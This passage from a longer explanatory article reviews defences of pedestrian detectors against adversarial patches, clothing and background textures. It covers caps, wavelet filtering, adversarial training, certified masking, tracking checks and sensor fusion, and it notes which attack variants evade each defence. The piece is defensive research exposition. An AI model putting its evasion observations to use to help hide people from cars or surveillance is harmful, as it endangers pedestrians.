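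A larger pattern also gives the attacker more freedom. Zhang and colleagues tested the defence FNC against square patches added digitally to photographs. With patches of the usual size, the detector kept an average precision of at least 53 percent with FNC, compared with 37 percent without it. When they made the patches one and a half times as wide and optimised them against FNC, the defence no longer gave an advantage.

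One likely reason is that a small patch has to produce a few very strong signals, which FNC can cap, while a large pattern can spread the same effect over many places. If twenty signals each lower $z$ by 0.15, $z$ falls by 3 in total, but each signal may be too weak for FNC to cap.

### Separating fine patterns from coarse ones

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, designed a masking method for both patches and clothes. It measures contrast at several scales with a wavelet transform. For four neighbouring pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$ in the upper row and $c$ and $d$ in the lower, the difference between the columns is

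$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + d - a - c)$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, fine stripes of 0.2 and 0.8 give a difference of 0.6, and plain cloth that varies between 0.50 and 0.55 gives 0.05. The program calculates similar differences between the rows and along the diagonals, and combines all three. It then merges each group of four pixels into one and repeats the calculation to find coarser patterns as well. At the finest scale, it blurs regions where the combined value, averaged over neighbouring positions, exceeds 0.17.

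At a coarse scale, the contour of a distant person can exceed the threshold too, so the program would blur the person. The method therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, one unblurred and three blurred at different scales, and merges the boxes. On the test computer, this raised the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. A car at 55 km/h travels only about half a metre in the extra time, but the system could no longer process 30 frames a second. A variant with one blurred image took 23.3 milliseconds, but its average precision was about nine points lower.

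An attacker can avoid the filter by using low contrast, so Zhang and colleagues combined it with a detector trained on faint noise. The table shows average precision in percent for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks. The PBCAT row comes from Li and colleagues, whose results for the undefended detector were almost identical.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Printed board | Patch on a T-shirt | All-over texture, 2022 | Camouflage texture, 2023 |
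| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 96 | 37 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wavelet filter only | 96 | 59 | 60 | 16 | 5 |
| Training on faint noise only | 96 | 55 | 10 | 29 | 40 |
| PBCAT | 95 | 78 | not tested | 60 | 56 |
| Filter and training on faint noise | 96 | 88 | 62 | 70 | 55 |

The combination clearly beats either part alone, except on the T-shirt, where the filter accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of almost 22 points over earlier defences, but their comparison leaves out PBCAT, which several of the same researchers had developed. On the three attacks that both studies used, the gain over PBCAT is about 6 points.

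The theoretical argument for combining the two parts has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that small changes to the pixels produce small wavelet values. From this they conclude that an attacker who keeps the wavelet values small can make only small changes to the pixels, which the trained detector can handle. But evenly brightening a large area from 0.2 to 0.7 changes every pixel a great deal and leaves the wavelet values inside the area at zero. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from the experiments.

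Those experiments are fairly thorough on the computer. Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks specifically against the filter, one of which kept the pattern's contrast too low for the filter to detect. That attack lowered average precision to 59 percent when the filter was used without the trained detector, but the two together still reached 93 percent. But the team ran this comparison only for the printed board, and clothes were the harder case throughout.

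In the physical test, the combined defence scored 100 percent on videos of people in two adversarial outfits. Both outfits were designed to fool the undefended detector, and training on faint noise alone scored 99 and 100 percent against them. In the 2025 clothing tests, the same kind of training stopped an outfit of this type but failed against one designed to defeat that training. No one has yet reported how well the combined defence works against real clothes designed to defeat it.

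### When the detector learns the pattern

Adversarial training can also lead a detector to treat adversarial textures as a sign of a person, if those textures appear only on people in the training images. The detector may then find everyone who wears such a texture, but also report a person when it appears on an empty bench.

PBCAT only partly guards against this. It places each patch at random within the box, so the detector can't infer the box's edges from the patch, and it leaves about half the objects without a patch. But every patch still lies on a labelled object, so a detector could learn to treat a patch as evidence that some object is there.

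*Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method, InsCAT, to break this association. InsCAT compares a person with an adversarial texture, the same person without it, and the texture without a person. It trains the detector to represent the two images of the person similarly and the texture alone differently.

With InsCAT, the false positive rate on texture without a person was 7.3 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for AT-Mix, another form of adversarial training. Its average precision, which measures how well the detector finds people under attack, was 82.3 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the best competing method. The precision figures are averages over attacks on driving scenes into which the researchers had rendered the textures. Both the false positive rate and the average precision are needed, because a detector that had learned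 to report a person wherever the texture appeared could find people under attack but also report people on empty benches.

In physical tests, the false positive rate was 1.8 percent and the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6 percent. Huang and colleagues describe their eight test textures as independently generated. If none of them was optimised against the finished detector, the results show that the detector resists unfamiliar patterns, but not whether it resists an adaptive attack.

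### What a guarantee covers

The defences so far are empirical, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a particular image.

ObjectSeeker, described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), provides such proofs for patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with a different area covered, and combines the results. It doesn't need to know where the patch is, or its shape or size. In simplified form, the proof for one person requires that

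$$\text{for every allowed patch } p \text{ there is a mask } m \text{ with } p \subseteq m \text{ and } f(x_m) = \text{person found}$$

where $x_m$ is the image with mask $m$ applied. In that copy the patch is completely covered, so its design can't affect the result. Even an attacker who knows the entire program can't hide this person with a patch from the allowed set.

The proof applies to individual people in test images, and a person without a certificate may or may not be safe from attack. According to the survey, ObjectSeeker certified 10 to 40 percentage points more than earlier methods, or two to six times as many cases, and lost about 1 percent of normal performance. These ranges imply that earlier methods certified at most about 40 percent of cases. The proof covers only attacks that hide people, not those that cause false alarms.

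The most important condition is that some mask covers the entire pattern and leaves enough of the person visible. Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, in *Adversarial Background*, violated this condition with a texture over the whole scene. In simulation, the texture lowered a small YOLOv5 detector's recall for people by 43 percentage points, and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker running, so the defence prevented about a fifth of the loss. The proof was of little use here, though it remains correct, since the allowed patches never included such a texture.

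Onoda and colleagues also displayed the scenes on a 70-inch monitor and filmed them. The texture prevented detection in 70 percent of frames, which shows that it still works when filmed by a camera. Covering an actual street would be much harder, although *Attack Anything* (2024) also reports that a background pattern alone disrupted recognition in physical tests. An all-over outfit creates a similar problem for ObjectSeeker on a smaller scale, because a mask that covers the clothes also covers most of the person.

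"Certified detection" is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests, because it covers detection of the attack, not of the pedestrian. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, which earlier methods could not certify. A car with such a system might receive a warning that its camera image was unreliable, but it would still have to decide whether to brake. *CertMask* (2025), which also covers the image with masks, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, although protecting against patterns on pedestrians' clothing would require handling both.

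Running a detector on many masked copies also takes time. Certified methods are too slow for many practical uses, according to both *TRACE* and Li and colleagues.

### Checking against earlier frames

If a tracked person disappears from the video in the middle of an empty square, the software can continue the track, lower the confidence threshold near the predicted position or raise an alarm. This additional check takes little computation because the tracker already predicts where the person should be.

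The check works best against attacks that succeed in only some frames. Even in the outfit that Zhou and colleagues optimised over entire walks, the wearer was detected at least once in most real clips, though perhaps not often enough for a tracker to start a track.

But patterned clothing may lower the detection score in every frame from the moment the person comes into view, so the system never forms a track to check against. For the same reason, combining the image with earlier frames helps mainly when the pattern was absent from those frames.

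False alarms limit how strictly an operator can set the check. Suppose 10,000 people cross the square each day and the detector briefly loses 1 percent of them for ordinary reasons, such as a dark coat in shade. An alarm for every unexplained disappearance would go off 100 times a day, almost certainly with no attacker present.

### Whether more sensors solve the problem

Thermal cameras, radar and lidar hardly register a printed pattern, so they seem a natural addition. How much they help depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time and how the software combines their readings.

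Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10 percent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person in 1 percent of cases. If the lidar misses 80 percent of the people the camera misses, both fail in 8 percent of cases, and the second sensor helps very little. A parked van that hides a child causes both sensors to miss the child, and heavy rain also causes shared failures. Shared software can have the same effect. In the Tempe crash, the sensors worked, but one program misclassified the woman and discarded her tracking history.

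The next table gives results calculated for three independent sensors: a camera, a radar and a lidar. Each normally misses 10 percent of pedestrians and reports a false one in 1 percent of frames. In the third column, an adversarial pattern makes the camera miss 90 percent of pedestrians.

| Rule for reporting a person | Missed normally | Missed when the camera is fooled | Frames with a false alarm |
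| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3% |
| At least two must agree | 2.8% | 17% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 92% | 0.0001% |

If detection by any one sensor is enough to report a pedestrian, a fooled camera hardly matters, but at 30 frames a second the system reports a false person almost every second. No manufacturer could let a car brake that often. Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but if the camera is fooled and the radar reflection is weak, the system misses a pedestrian that the lidar has correctly detected.

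Many newer systems use a neural network to combine the sensors, and its learned weights can override a correct sensor in the same way. Suppose the camera normally contributes 2.0 to $z$, the lidar 0.9 and the radar 0.3, with a constant of −1.5, which gives a score of 0.85. If a print changes the camera's contribution to −1.0, the score drops to 0.21, although the lidar and radar readings are unchanged. A network trained on ordinary driving, where the camera is usually the best guide to what an object is, may well learn such weights.

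The other sensors also have weaknesses. Yong and colleagues fooled thermal detectors with a cold shape (see the previous section). Attackers can also inject false points into lidar data. In *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, Cho found that the best distance threshold for exposing these points was short when they were densely injected and longer when they were sparse.

A system can also look for agreement instead of counting votes with fixed weights. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that share what they perceive, by repeatedly sampling teammates and checking for consensus. The method doesn't require knowledge of the attack, but it protects a robot only if enough of its teammates are right. If only one sensor detects a pedestrian, that correct detection could be rejected.

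More sensors probably help, and they certainly make an attacker's task harder, but no published test seems to have measured how often a system with cameras, radar, lidar and thermal sensors misses people in adversarial clothes. The night braking tests and the multi-camera test described earlier show only that adding radar or more cameras doesn't reliably prevent misses.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

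A manufacturer can't count on keeping a defence secret. Attackers can study published methods or obtain leaked software, and a garment that fools a detector once will keep working until somebody updates the detector. *AdROD* (2026), a defence that adds random variation to the detector, therefore distinguishes a weak test, which uses patterns made for the undefended detector, from a strong one, in which the attacker knows everything except the random numbers drawn while the system is running. It is reasonable to assume those numbers stay secret, since the system draws new ones each time.

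The difference between such tests can be enormous. In Zhang and colleagues' wavelet study, LGS achieved an average precision of 99 percent on videos of real camouflage clothes made for the undefended detector, and 4 percent against an adaptive version on the computer. (Part of the gap may come from the change from real clothes to rendered ones.)

Adaptive attacks are hard to run well. Some defences make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to mask a region, which give the attacker's program no gradient to follow. A simple attack then fails, and the defence looks stronger than it is. Researchers avoid this by replacing the yes-or-no step with an approximation when they calculate the gradient. Even then, one failed attack doesn't show that others would fail, so people who didn't build the defence should test it too. The clothing tests, PBCAT and the wavelet filter all have authors in common,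 as do the two clothing textures used to test both defences.

The physical test proposed in the previous section, with plain clothes, a bold print and a published adversarial outfit, therefore also needs an outfit optimised against the complete defence. At least one outfit should use a type of pattern that the developers never used for training or tuning. The number of people matters more than the number of frames. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 percent of people, testers would need to test about 300 different people without a single miss.

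Tests of a defence should include ordinary prints, because the defence can misclassify them as attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' rendered images, the undefended Faster R-CNN detected people in harmless random textures with an average precision of 89 percent. Adding SAC lowered this to 48 percent. A buyer who installed SAC to catch rare attackers could therefore fail to detect many people in boldly patterned shirts.

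For each kind of clothing, testers should plot the miss rate against false alarms per hour over the full range of confidence thresholds. They should also state how much overlap a box needs to count as a match. *VFACamou* (2026) uses an overlap of only 0.1, while the 2025 clothing tests required more than 0.5. If the detector's box has an overlap of 0.3, the attack counts as a success under the 0.5 rule but not under the 0.1 rule, so their success rates aren't comparable.

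Defences also need a demanding test of their accuracy when there is no attack. On easy photographs of people, the wavelet defence did not appear to reduce accuracy. On a broader collection, with a score that also measures how precisely the boxes fit, accuracy fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Testers should report results for small, distant and partly hidden people separately, because a detector is most likely to miss them.

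Finally, the complete product has to pass testing. A surveillance system should be measured by how many people it never reported and how many false alarms staff had to check, and a car by how fast it was still moving when it reached the dummy and how often it braked on an empty road. The test should include the tracker, the other sensors and the normal processing delay, because if a defence recovers the correct box half a second late, a car at 55 km/h has already travelled almost eight metres further.
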